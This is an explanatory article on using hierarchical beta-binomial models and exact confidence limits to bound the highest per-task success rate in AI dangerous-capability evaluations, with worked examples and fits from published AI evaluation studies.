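# Hierarchical beta-binomial models and upper bounds on the highest task success rate in AI capability tests

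## Task success rates and the claim that a model cannot do something

A hierarchical beta-binomial model is a statistical model for estimating many success rates together when there is little data on each. It suits tests of AI systems for dangerous capabilities, which usually consist of a set of tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, with a handful of tries at each. Evaluators often want an upper bound from the results, which is a figure that the system's success rate is unlikely to exceed. The rate that matters most for safety is usually the one on the task the system does best.

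An *attempt* is one independent run of the system on one task, which the evaluator scores as a success or a failure. The *task rate* is the true probability that the system succeeds on one attempt at a given task. Nobody observes a task rate directly. An evaluator who sees 3 successes in 10 attempts has an observed success rate of 30%, but the task rate could easily be 15% or 50%. The *highest task rate* is the largest task rate in a stated set of tasks.

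### Inability arguments

In an inability argument, a developer or evaluator infers from a system's failures on tests that it lacks a dangerous capability. If a system cannot do the harmful thing, its inclinations and the strength of its safeguards matter much less. The inference requires tests that resemble the dangerous activity or are easier than it, and a system that was really trying, with tools as good as an attacker would supply. Statistics can establish how low the success rate must be, given so many failed attempts, but not whether the tests and the system met these requirements.

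Developers were still arguing this way in late 2026. The AI company Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims nobody intended. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though it lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

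Anthropic's judgements about weapons have a similar form. Its "CB-1" capabilities concern known chemical and biological weapons, and its "CB-2" capabilities concern novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence from the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. Teams wrote reports with the model's help, and no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and was not convinced that the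 method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

Graders put those reports on a scale, so methods that count successes and failures do not apply to them directly. Still, "nobody scored above 3" describes the best result, which is the right kind of claim for an inability argument. An average feasibility score could have hidden one excellent report among many poor ones. Such exercises also take up a lot of experts' time, which limits the number of attempts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the preceding model, draws attention to Anthropic's dependence on human-intensive evaluations.

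Sometimes a model fails too few tasks to support an upper bound. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR concluded that these tests could not provide such a bound. METR still believed that the model was "likely unable" to automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably. It could base that judgment on trends across earlier models, a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, and the mistakes it had seen the model make.

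### The average and the highest task rate

Suppose a system succeeds on 30% of attempts at one task and never succeeds at nineteen others. Someone who uses it to try the first task ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, of succeeding at least once, even though the system's average success rate of 1.5% makes it look incapable. Adding eighty more tasks that it never solves would lower the average to 0.3% without changing the 97%.

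The general formula for at least one success in k attempts at a task with rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^k. It works against the evaluator twice over, since a short test is likely to miss a modest task rate that a patient attacker would eventually profit from:

| Task rate | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 35% | over 99.9% |
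| 5% | 60% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% |

The average is the right figure for an attacker who does not know which of the twenty tasks is solvable and picks one at random for each attempt. This attacker succeeds on 1.5% of attempts and needs about 67 attempts per success. The average applies only until the first success, which reveals the solvable task. After that, the attacker needs 3.3 attempts per success.

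How much a low rate protects anyone also depends on what a retry costs. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, by a company that sets cyber challenges for AI models, proposes a measure called expected cost per success: the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If a model solves a challenge in 1% of runs and a run costs $1, an attacker can expect to spend $100 on average. (This is an average, and the table shows that about a third of such attackers would still have nothing after a hundred runs.)

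Irregular gives two worked examples from its own challenges. In one, which involved the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so a success cost $224. In the other, the model had to move through a network and exploit a known vulnerability. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, but at $40.18 each, so a success cost $965. The challenge with the higher success rate was more than four times as expensive to beat, partly because the evaluators limited runs to 100 steps in the first challenge and 1,000 in the second. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost is this manageable.

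The argument holds for attackers who can try again at little risk, such as criminals who target many systems and need to break into only a few. As Irregular acknowledges, it is much weaker for a state agency with one well-defended target. A failed attempt may alert the defenders or permanently close off the route, so the chance of success within the first few tries matters more than the price.

A challenge with no successes has no expected cost per success, because the formula would divide by zero. Irregular regards such a result as a likely capability threshold, provided that the evaluator reports how much money was spent on the attempts, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. This condition is important because a model with a 1% success rate on a task will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time, so a short test can hardly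 distinguish that rate from zero.

### Twenty tasks, ten attempts each

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model attempts each of twenty tasks ten times, for 200 attempts in all. In **case A**, every attempt fails. In **case B**, the model succeeds in 3 of its 10 attempts at one task and fails every attempt at the other nineteen.

Start with a single task from case A. If its task rate is p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely this becomes. The evaluator can look for the value of p at which n straight failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

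(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the *exact upper limit* for zero successes. If the task rate were any higher, the evaluator would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. The limit is a one-sided 95% confidence limit, which means that whatever the true task rate is, limits computed this way will be at or above it in at least 95% of repeated tests. The frequency with which this happens is the method's *coverage*. The zero-success limit is approximately 3/n.

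If a system fails all ten attempts at one task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%, so it could still succeed one time in four. In Irregular's terms, if each attempt costs $1, the evaluator has ruled out only an expected cost per success below about $3.90.

Pooling all 200 attempts as if they were attempts at one task lowers the limit to 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.5%. This is a correct upper bound on the average of the twenty task rates, but not on the highest rate. It holds even if the rates differ widely, because for any given average, 200 straight failures are most probable when all the tasks have the same rate. Unequal rates therefore only make the limit more conservative.

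The 1.5% figure, however, is a valid bound on the highest task rate only if all the tasks have the same success rate. An average of 1.5% over twenty tasks could mean a rate of 30% on one task and zero on the rest. The ten failures on that one task lower the 30% limit to 25.9%, and failures on the other nineteen can't lower it further unless the evaluator assumes some connection between the tasks. The 25.9% bound needs no such assumption, and it also holds for the highest of the twenty task rates without any correction for the number of tasks, for a reason covered with the other bounds on that rate. Neither figure bounds the success rate on an untested task.

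Case B shows how merging tasks can understate the success rate on one of them. Three successes in 200 attempts give an overall success rate of 1.5%, and treating everything as one task gives an exact upper limit of 3.8%. But all three successes came from 10 attempts at a single task, for which the corresponding lower and upper limits are 8.7% and 60.7%. The merged upper limit is less than half of the lowest rate reasonably compatible with that task's results. It is implausible that the successes fell on one task by luck, because if all twenty tasks had the same rate, all three would do so only about once in 550 times.

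### The price of testing each task alone

An evaluator who does not want to assume anything about how the tasks are related can run more attempts. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n instead of p gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. Lowering the upper limit for one task to 5% takes 59 attempts, all of them failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

Twenty tasks would need 1,180 or 5,980 attempts, compared with the 200 in the example. At $40.18 per run, the cost of Irregular's network challenge, 5,980 attempts would cost about $240,000, excluding human graders. Both totals assume that the model never succeeds. If it succeeds once in the 59 attempts at a task, the upper limit for that task rises to 7.8%, and the evaluator would need 93 attempts with only that one success to bring it back to 5%.

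This drawback is the reason for pooling, which means using the results on one task to inform the estimate for another. If a system has failed at nineteen hacking tasks, most people would expect it to do badly at the twentieth, so it seems wasteful to estimate each task's success rate as though nothing were known. The difficulty is using that expectation without assuming that the tasks are identical, an assumption needed to treat the 1.5% figure as a bound on the highest rate.

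### Priors, posteriors and the beta distribution

Bayesian statistics can express such an expectation as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the task rate before any attempt at the task. After the attempts, the evaluator multiplies the prior weight of each possible rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate, then rescales so that the total is one. This gives the *posterior*. The *posterior upper bound* is the value that the task rate stays below with 95% posterior probability. It resembles the exact upper limit, but it depends on the prior as well as the data.

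The usual prior for a rate is the *beta distribution*, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate is equally plausible, while Beta(1, 19) has a mean of 5% and puts most of its weight near zero. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the updated distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(a + s, b + f), so a and b behave like successes and failures counted before the test.

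Ten failures turn the flat prior into Beta(1, 11), with a posterior upper bound of 23.8%, close to the exact limit of 25.9%. A second evaluator who starts from Beta(1, 19) gets Beta(1, 29) from the same ten failures, with an upper bound of 9.8%, which is less than half the first bound even though no extra attempts were run.

The task with 3 successes in case B shows the risk in this. The flat prior gives Beta(4, 8) and an estimated success rate of 33%, while Beta(1, 19) gives Beta(4, 26) and an estimate of 13%. If the system can solve that task three times in ten, the second evaluator has underestimated its success rate by more than half. The source of the prior therefore matters a good deal. An evaluator with twenty tasks has some evidence to base it on, since the results on all the tasks show roughly how high the rates are and how much they vary. A hierarchical model estimates the prior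 from those results. This leads to partial pooling, in which the estimate for each task also uses results from the others, to a degree that the data help to set.

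## The hierarchical beta-binomial model

To learn a prior from the test results, an evaluator needs to specify how the tasks are related. The hierarchical beta-binomial model does this with three levels. The lowest describes the attempts at each task, the middle describes how success rates vary across tasks, and the top describes the evaluator's uncertainty about that variation.

### Three levels

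Suppose a system makes n attempts at a task with rate p. The number of successes, y, then has a binomial distribution:

P(y | p) = C(n, y) × p^y × (1 − p)^(n−y).

C(n, y) is the number of orders in which y successes and n − y failures can occur, and the rest of the formula is the probability of each order. The attempts must be independent once the task rate is fixed. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use the model in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* and point out that this requirement excludes methods in which one attempt informs the next, such as repairing code after reading its error messages.

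On the middle level, each task rate comes from a beta distribution, the *population distribution*. The parameters a and b are easier to interpret as a mean, μ = a/(a + b), and a *concentration*, r = a + b. In these terms,

p ~ Beta(rμ, r(1 − μ)),

where ~ means "has the distribution". The variance of the task rates is μ(1 − μ)/(r + 1), so a large r packs them tightly around the mean. For Beta(1, 19), r is 20 and the standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points. With the same 5% mean and r = 2, it is 12.6 points.

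Every task has the same μ and r. This makes sense if the tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that before testing we have no reason to expect a higher success rate on one than on another.

The top level is the *hyperprior*, which is a prior on μ and r. A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, treats all values of μ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and gives r a density proportional to r^(−2.5) for values above 1. The tutorial cites a standard textbook for this choice, but *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model* (Tak and Morris, 2015) gives the same textbook's hyperprior as r^(−1.5). The textbook defines the hyperprior in terms of a and b, and changing to μ and r multiplies the density by r. The tutorial's steeper density favours smaller values of r, and therefore less pooling.

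Tak and Morris credit the beta-binomial distribution to Skellam (1948) and a regression version to Williams (1982) and to Kahn and Raftery (1996). The regression version replaces the common mean with a separate mean for each group, predicted from known features. In one of Tak and Morris's examples, the groups are hospitals and the feature is how risky each hospital's cases are. An evaluator could treat tasks as the groups and use the time each task takes a human expert as the feature.

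### The posterior for one task

Suppose for now that μ and r are known. To update the prior for one task, the evaluator multiplies the beta curve by the binomial probability. The powers of p add up, as do the powers of 1 − p:

p^(rμ−1) × (1 − p)^(r(1−μ)−1) × p^y × (1 − p)^(n−y) = p^(rμ+y−1) × (1 − p)^(r(1−μ)+n−y−1).

C(n, y) does not depend on p, so it drops out when the evaluator rescales the curve. The result is the earlier rule for updating a beta prior, now in terms of μ and r:

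p | y ~ Beta(rμ + y, r(1 − μ) + n − y).

Its mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both:

(rμ + y)/(r + n) = [r/(r + n)] × μ + [n/(r + n)] × (y/n).

The estimate for a task is a weighted average of the population mean and the task's observed success rate. The weight on the population mean, r/(r + n), is called the *shrinkage factor* because it determines how far the estimate moves from the observed rate towards the population mean. This movement is called *shrinkage*.

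The concentration works like a number of imaginary attempts that the model adds to every task, with a share μ of them succeeding. Beta(1, 19) adds twenty imaginary attempts with one success. After ten real attempts, the imaginary ones still outnumber them two to one, so the shrinkage factor is 2/3. This is why that prior pulled the estimate for a task with 3 successes in 10 attempts down to 13%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts the shrinkage factor would be only 1/6, and the estimate would be 26%. (The Stan tutorial counts r − 2 imaginary attempts, because it treats the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), as containing no data. For the weighted average, the right number is r.)

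Imaginary attempts also narrow the posterior. If m is the posterior mean, the posterior variance is m(1 − m)/(r + n + 1), so adding ten imaginary attempts reduces it as much as adding ten real ones with the same success rate. Pooling can therefore give tight bounds after a short test. But an evaluator who overestimates r will put too much weight on the population mean and be too confident in the result.

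### Successes on a task whose rate is unknown

Averaging the binomial probability over the population distribution gives the beta-binomial distribution, also called the marginal distribution of the data:

P(y | μ, r) = C(n, y) × B(rμ + y, r(1 − μ) + n − y) / B(rμ, r(1 − μ)).

B(a, b) is the beta function, the area under the curve v^(a−1) × (1 − v)^(b−1) between v = 0 and v = 1. The probability of y successes is therefore the number of orders in which the successes and failures can occur, multiplied by the area under the updated curve and divided by the area under the original curve.

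An urn model gives the same probabilities without any integrals. The urn starts with rμ success balls and r(1 − μ) failure balls (fractions are allowed). Each attempt is a random draw, after which the ball goes back with another of the same kind. After y successes in n draws, the next draw is a success with probability (rμ + y)/(r + n), which is the posterior mean.

The urn also shows why attempts at the same task are correlated. The chance of a success is (rμ + 1)/(r + 1) after one success and rμ/(r + 1) after one failure. The difference, 1/(r + 1), equals the correlation between the two attempts, as it does for any two yes-or-no outcomes with the same overall probability. Under Beta(1, 19), a first success raises the chance for the next attempt from 5% to 9.5%, while a first failure lowers it to 4.8%. The attempts are correlated only because the evaluator does not know the task's success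 rate and each result is evidence about it, not because one attempt influences another.

Some authors use this correlation as the second parameter instead of r. *Social Media Data for Population Mapping* (2026), for example, models the number of Facebook users in each region with a parameter ρ, where r = (1 − ρ)/ρ, so ρ = 0.05 corresponds to r = 19.

The correlation makes the number of successes on a task more variable than a binomial count with the same mean. Its variance is

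nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)/(r + 1)].

The part before the brackets is the binomial variance, and the brackets contain the increase due to differences between tasks. For ten attempts under Beta(1, 19), these differences increase the variance by 43%. Both complete failures and high scores become more common. The chance of no success in ten attempts is 66%, compared with 60% if every task had a success rate of exactly 5%, and the chance of three or more successes is 3.3% rather than 1.2%.

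With one attempt per task, n − 1 is zero and the extra variance disappears, so the data contain no information about r, however many tasks there are. An evaluator can still estimate the average rate, but any pooling depends entirely on the hyperprior for r.

### From all-or-nothing tasks to identical tasks

Populations with the same mean can differ enormously in their highest task rates. The following figures are for a mean of 5%:

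| r | Correlation between attempts | Share of tasks with a rate above 30% | Chance that 10 attempts at a task all fail | Shrinkage factor after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 1 | 5% | 95% | Near 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 5.5% | 81% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.005 | Practically 0 | 61% | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 60% | 1 |

As r approaches zero, the model approaches one in which the system always succeeds on 5% of tasks and never on the rest, so repeating a task adds no information after the first attempt. As r approaches infinity, every task's success rate approaches 5% and the model reduces to complete pooling. Tak and Morris show that the chance of n straight failures falls as r grows and always lies between (1 − μ)^n and 1 − μ.

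A very small r is a strong assumption about the tasks, even though the resulting estimates hardly differ from the observed success rates. With μ = 5% and r = 0.1, a single failure lowers a task's estimated success rate from 5% to 0.45%, and ten failures lower it to 0.05%. The flat prior (μ = 50%, r = 2) still gives an estimate of 8.3% after ten failures. An evaluator who wants to avoid borrowing between tasks should therefore not simply set r close to zero.

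The shape of the beta curve near zero depends on its first parameter, rμ. If rμ is above 1, the curve starts at zero height and rises to a hump. If rμ is below 1, the exponent of p in the curve's formula, rμ − 1, is negative, so the curve climbs without limit as p approaches zero. Under the model, many tasks are then nearly impossible and a few have much higher success rates. For a mean of 5%, rμ equals 1 when r = 20. If r drops below about 1.05 at that mean, the curve also climbs without limit as p approaches 1 and becomes U-shaped.

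The same parameter determines how much an attacker gains from making many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives that, when k is large, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts at each is proportional to k^(−rμ). Under Beta(1, 19), doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the unsolved share. Under Beta(0.1, 1.9), which has the same mean but r = 2, the number of attempts must increase about a thousandfold to halve it.

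### Fixing, estimating or averaging over μ and r

In practice μ and r are unknown. An evaluator can choose them in advance, estimate them from the results and then treat them as known, or average over all their plausible values.

Choosing the beta distribution's parameters in advance gives a *fixed prior*. The calculation is easy, but nothing is learned about the population of tasks, so results on one task don't affect the estimate for another. The conclusion can also come from the prior rather than the data. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses an almost fixed prior in a simulation with two AI models and three question-answering tasks. Model B was truly better, but only on the first task, where it answered 115 of 200 questions correctly and model A answered 100. Both scored exactly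 50% on the two larger tasks. An interval for the difference between the models, computed by resampling the answers, included zero. The hierarchical model, whose prior added about 4,000 imaginary answers per task, correctly favoured model B.

But those imaginary answers had a success rate of about 50% for model A and 52.5% for model B, so model B was ahead before the test began. If both had received the 50% prior, model B's estimate on the first task would have been 50.4%, too close to model A's 50% to tell the two models apart. The simulation shows that a correct and very strong prior improves the result, but this is little help to an evaluator who does not already know which prior is correct.

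#### Plug-in estimates

The second approach is *empirical Bayes*. The evaluator finds the maximum-likelihood estimate of μ and r, which is the pair that maximizes the product of the beta-binomial probabilities of each task's results. The evaluator then plugs this pair into the formula for each task's posterior. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this with 57 mathematics problems, fitting one beta distribution per language model and using it as the fixed prior for every problem.

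A simpler version matches the mean and variance of a beta distribution to those of the data, as *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) does for crime rates in towns. With few attempts per task, this can be misleading because the observed success rates vary more than the true ones. If the true r is 20, μ is 5% and each task gets ten attempts, the standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points for the true rates and 8.2 points for the observed rates. An evaluator who uses the observed figure as if it were the true one will get an r of about 6 on average. Subtracting the variance expected from chance alone corrects this error.

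When the observed rates vary no more than chance alone would produce, the maximum-likelihood estimate of r can be infinite. The plug-in method then treats all the tasks as identical, even though a short test could easily have missed real differences. If every attempt has failed, the estimates are unusable, for reasons discussed with the choice of prior for such data.

Even when the estimates look sensible, the plug-in method ignores the uncertainty about them. Tak, Kelly and Morris (2016), in *Rgbp*, which describes a software package for these models, split the variance of a task's rate into two parts:

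Var(p | data) = E[m(1 − m)/(r + n + 1) | data] + Var(m | data).

The first part is the posterior variance given μ and r, averaged over their plausible values. The second part is the variance of the posterior mean, m, as μ and r range over those values. The plug-in method keeps only the first part, evaluated at a single pair of values. If only r is uncertain, the second part equals the squared distance between the observed rate and μ, multiplied by the variance of the shrinkage factor. Omitting it therefore matters most for the task whose observed rate is furthest from μ, which may be the task that worries a safety evaluator.

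An example in the Stan tutorial uses data on 18 baseball players, each with 45 attempts to hit. The central 80% posterior interval for r ran from about 25 to 210, which corresponds to shrinkage factors from 36% to 82%. The best player, Roberto Clemente, succeeded in 18 of his 45 attempts, or 40%. With a population mean of 27%, his estimated rate is 35% at the low value of r and 29% at the high value. An evaluator who used only one of these values would get a single estimate, with no indication that the other value of r was almost as plausible.

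#### Full Bayesian fitting

The third approach treats μ and r as uncertain. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of a pair (μ, r) is proportional to its hyperprior density multiplied by the beta-binomial probabilities of all the tasks' results. A computer draws a pair from this posterior, then draws a rate for each task from Beta(rμ + y, r(1 − μ) + n − y), and repeats this thousands of times. A task's posterior upper bound is the 95th percentile of its draws.

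Longjohn and colleagues note that the full posterior has no closed-form solution, so they sample from it by simulation, as does the Stan tutorial. In the baseball example, this gave Clemente an estimate of 32%, with an 80% interval from 26% to 39%. The interval includes the uncertainty about how far to shrink his results, but it also depends on the hyperprior, especially since 18 players provide little information about r.

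Full Bayesian intervals can have the wrong coverage. Tak and colleagues provide a check in which the user chooses values of μ and r, simulates many sets of true rates and results, fits the model to each set of results, and counts how often the intervals contain the true rates. This can reveal a bad fitting method or hyperprior. But the check cannot show whether a beta distribution describes real tasks, because the simulated rates also come from a beta distribution.

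### Normal effects on the log-odds scale

The hierarchical beta-binomial model is easily confused with another way of pooling success rates. In that alternative, the *log-odds* of each task rate, ln(p/(1 − p)), come from a normal distribution:

ln(p/(1 − p)) ~ Normal(m, σ), where m is now the mean log-odds and σ their standard deviation.

Statisticians call the differences between tasks *random effects*. The log-odds can take any value, so it is easy to add the effects of several factors, such as a task's subject or the amount of computation allowed. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses this form to pool results within and across subject areas. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) uses regressions with random effects to pool five laboratory tasks.

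The normal log-odds model also shrinks estimates towards an average, but it has no exact equivalent of r/(r + n), and its posterior for one task is not a beta distribution. The two models differ most at very low success rates. As p approaches zero, the density of the normal log-odds model always falls to zero, whereas a beta density with rμ below 1 rises without limit.

The Stan tutorial fitted both models to the baseball data. The players' estimated rates ranged from 22% to 32% under the beta model and from 24% to 29% under the normal model. Clemente's 80% interval was 26–39% under the beta model and 25–35% under the normal model. The tutorial attributes the stronger pull toward the average to the normal prior on log-odds. But the two fits also used different hyperpriors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distribution's shape.

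### Beta distributions around a predicted rate

A beta distribution can also appear in a model without describing the differences between tasks. In one of their models, Luettgau and colleagues first predict a success rate from the AI system, the difficulty level, the reasoning setting and a normal random effect for the individual task. They then draw the actual rate for each combination from

Beta(qφ, (1 − q)φ),

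where q is the predicted rate. The formula has the same form as the population distribution, with φ in the place of r. But q already includes an adjustment for the task, so φ describes only how far the actual rates stray from their predictions. The differences between tasks are mostly in the random effect. A large φ is compatible with very different tasks, and φ/(φ + n) is the weight on a task's own predicted rate, not on the average of all the tasks.

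*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) has a similar layer, closer to the regression version of the beta-binomial model. It centres a beta distribution on each question's predicted success rate, and the distribution's spread accounts for variation the predictions miss. If the predictions are good, the concentration will be high even when some questions are easy and others nearly impossible. Evaluators should therefore check what the beta distribution is centred on before taking a high published concentration as evidence that tasks are alike.

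## What fits to AI evaluation data have shown

An evaluator's gain from pooling depends on how much true success rates vary between tasks. Since 2025, several groups have published relevant results from assistant tasks, hacking challenges, mathematics problems and code editing, and from one trial of people working with AI in a laboratory.

### HiBayES on the GAIA benchmark

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES comes with a worked example on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models: o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5-preview from OpenAI, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model made about ten attempts at each task (fewer for GPT-4.5-preview). o1 and o3-mini repeated this at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11,650 attempts across the four models.

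On most tasks, the models succeeded every time or failed every time, and intermediate success rates were rare. Luettgau and colleagues took this to mean that many of the tasks were too easy or too hard to show small differences between the models. They used a beta-binomial model because a beta distribution can put most of its weight near 0 and 1.

The beta distribution in their model, as noted earlier, surrounds a predicted rate, q, with concentration φ. The prediction follows the formula

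ln(q/(1 − q)) = model effect + difficulty effect + g × reasoning effort + task effect.

The coefficient g measures how much reasoning effort helps, separately for each AI model and difficulty level. Three of the priors matter most here:

| Quantity | Prior | What the prior expects |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean, in log-odds | Normal(0, 1) | 95% probability of a rate between 12% and 88% |
| Standard deviation of the task effects, in log-odds | HalfNormal(0.5) | Median 0.34, 95% probability of less than 0.98 |
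| Concentration φ | Gamma(1, 0.1) | Mean 10, median 6.9, 95% probability of less than 30 |

A half-normal distribution is a normal distribution folded at zero, so it covers only positive values. The 0.1 in the gamma prior is a rate, which makes this an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The prior for q is wider than the first row suggests, because q depends on other terms besides the overall mean, and those terms have their own priors.

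Under these priors, tasks are likely to be much more alike than GAIA's are. If the task effects have a standard deviation of 0.34, a task one standard deviation easier than average has a success rate of only 58% when the average task's is 50%. When q is 50%, the beta distribution is U-shaped only if φ is below 2, which has a prior probability of 18%. With 11,650 attempts, the data can outweigh both priors, but the choice of prior matters more when an evaluator has only 200 attempts and no successes.

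#### What the beta layer added

Luettgau and colleagues compared this model with a binomial one using WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion. WAIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data. It starts from the fit to the existing data and deducts a penalty for the model's flexibility. The beta-binomial model did better, and the researchers recommend it for tests of AI agents in general. (Whether a better WAIC also protects the exceptional task depends on the assumed tail.)

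The binomial model is described as ignoring differences between tasks, but its equation has the same task effect as the beta-binomial model's. It lacks the separate beta draw for each combination of AI model, task and reasoning effort. The comparison is therefore evidence that a single difficulty score per task is not enough, because one AI model can solve a task that another of similar overall ability fails. It is weaker evidence that a beta distribution describes how one system's success rates vary across tasks.

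It also doesn't rule out normal effects on the log-odds scale. When the median rate is 50%, these effects also produce a distribution with two peaks if their standard deviation exceeds about 1.4. The HalfNormal(0.5) prior assigns a probability of only about 0.5% to standard deviations that large, so the binomial model was at some disadvantage on data like these.

The exercise measured the effect of reasoning effort. More effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and helped o1 on all but the hard tasks.

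### Two hacking benchmarks

A network of government AI institutes ran a larger test of the same framework. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-source models, called Model E and Model F, on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The sets were Cybench, which has 40 professional-level challenges, and InterCode CTF, which has 79. The testers ran ten attempts per task, then repeated the tests with different prompts, tools, token limits and temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is).

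Of the various statistical models tried, the one chosen was a hierarchical beta-binomial with tasks nested within benchmarks. With this nesting, the estimate for a Cybench task borrows information mainly from other Cybench tasks. A deeper hierarchy, which also grouped the benchmarks into domains, fitted slightly worse. The main effects had Normal(0, 1) priors. The interactions had narrower Normal(0, 0.5) priors, partly because the fitting procedure converged better with them.

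The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the testers varied. In one set of runs, Model E averaged 67.5% on InterCode CTF and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F averaged 56.5% and 8.2%. Prompts and tools had no significant effect, and higher temperatures lowered the success rate only for Model E.

The gap between the benchmarks shows why the nesting matters. If an evaluator treated all 119 tasks as one population, Model E's mean would be about 48%, and the beta-binomial model would shrink the estimate for a Cybench task towards that mean, which is far above the typical Cybench rate. For an upper bound, this error is at least cautious, but estimates for the InterCode tasks would be pulled down instead.

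### How common all-or-nothing results are

The pattern seen on GAIA was much weaker on InterCode CTF, where Model E had both successes and failures on 39 of the 79 tasks (49%) and Model F on 45 (57%).

A study of code editing lies at the other extreme. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) asked seven AI models to correct 36 synthetic R scripts. Each model received the requested changes either as a plain list or as comments quoting the relevant line of code, and made 13 attempts at each script in each format. All 13 attempts had the same outcome in 81.9% of the 504 combinations of model, script and format.

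Lamberti used a linear model for the probability of success, not a beta-binomial model. The usual choice, a logistic regression with task effects, was ruled out because it had no finite maximum-likelihood estimate for tasks with such uniform results. The uniformity also meant that repeated attempts added little information. For one AI model, 468 pairs of attempts (one in each format) were about as informative about the effect of the format as 38 independent pairs would have been.

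A rough calculation converts these figures into values of the concentration r. If the mean task rate is 50%, a beta population with r of about 0.13 gives the same result on every attempt for 82% of tasks after 13 attempts. For InterCode CTF, a mean of 56.5% and an r of about 0.8 give mixed results on 57% of tasks after ten attempts, which matches Model F's results. Each value of r is matched to only one statistic, and Lamberti's 82% combines seven AI models of very different ability.

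Both populations are U-shaped. In InterCode CTF, half the tasks gave mixed results, but more than 99% would have if every task had a success rate of 56.5%, so the tasks still differed greatly from one another. The corresponding shrinkage factors are about 1% for the code-editing data and 7% for InterCode CTF, so an evaluator who learned r from results like these would share almost no information between tasks.

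#### What a row of failures can hide

Such a small r still implies a strong assumption about tasks with no successes. In the population with r = 0.13 and a mean of 50%, 13 straight failures lower a task's estimated success rate to 0.5%, while the exact upper limit for the same 13 failures is 20.6%.

A task's true success rate can be above 0% even if every attempt fails, or below 100% even if every attempt succeeds. About half of all tasks with a 5% success rate would produce 13 failures in 13 attempts, and a chart of observed success rates would put them in the same column as impossible tasks.

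Some zeros come from the test set-up. In Lamberti's study, one model never produced an edit in the required format on the longer scripts, and another mostly garbled the markers around its edits. In the joint exercise, an AI scan of InterCode CTF transcripts flagged problems with internet access on almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and on very few easy ones. This does not prove that missing access caused the failures, but where it did, the model may succeed once the environment is fixed.

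On the 18 longest scripts, the model llama3.1 failed all 54 attempts when it received the comments as a plain list. When the same comments quoted the code, 8.5% of its attempts succeeded, spread over nine scripts. Lamberti does not consider the evidence for this difference strong, because it rests on few tasks. But the possibility that a change of format alone can produce successes should worry anyone making an inability argument, since an attacker can try other formats.

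Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including GAIA, in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They found that changing the *scaffold*, the software that gives an AI model its tools and turns its output into actions, can change which tasks the model solves without improving its overall score. An evaluator who looks only at the average would miss this change, which could include a large shift in the highest task success rate.

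### Stable rankings and understated uncertainty

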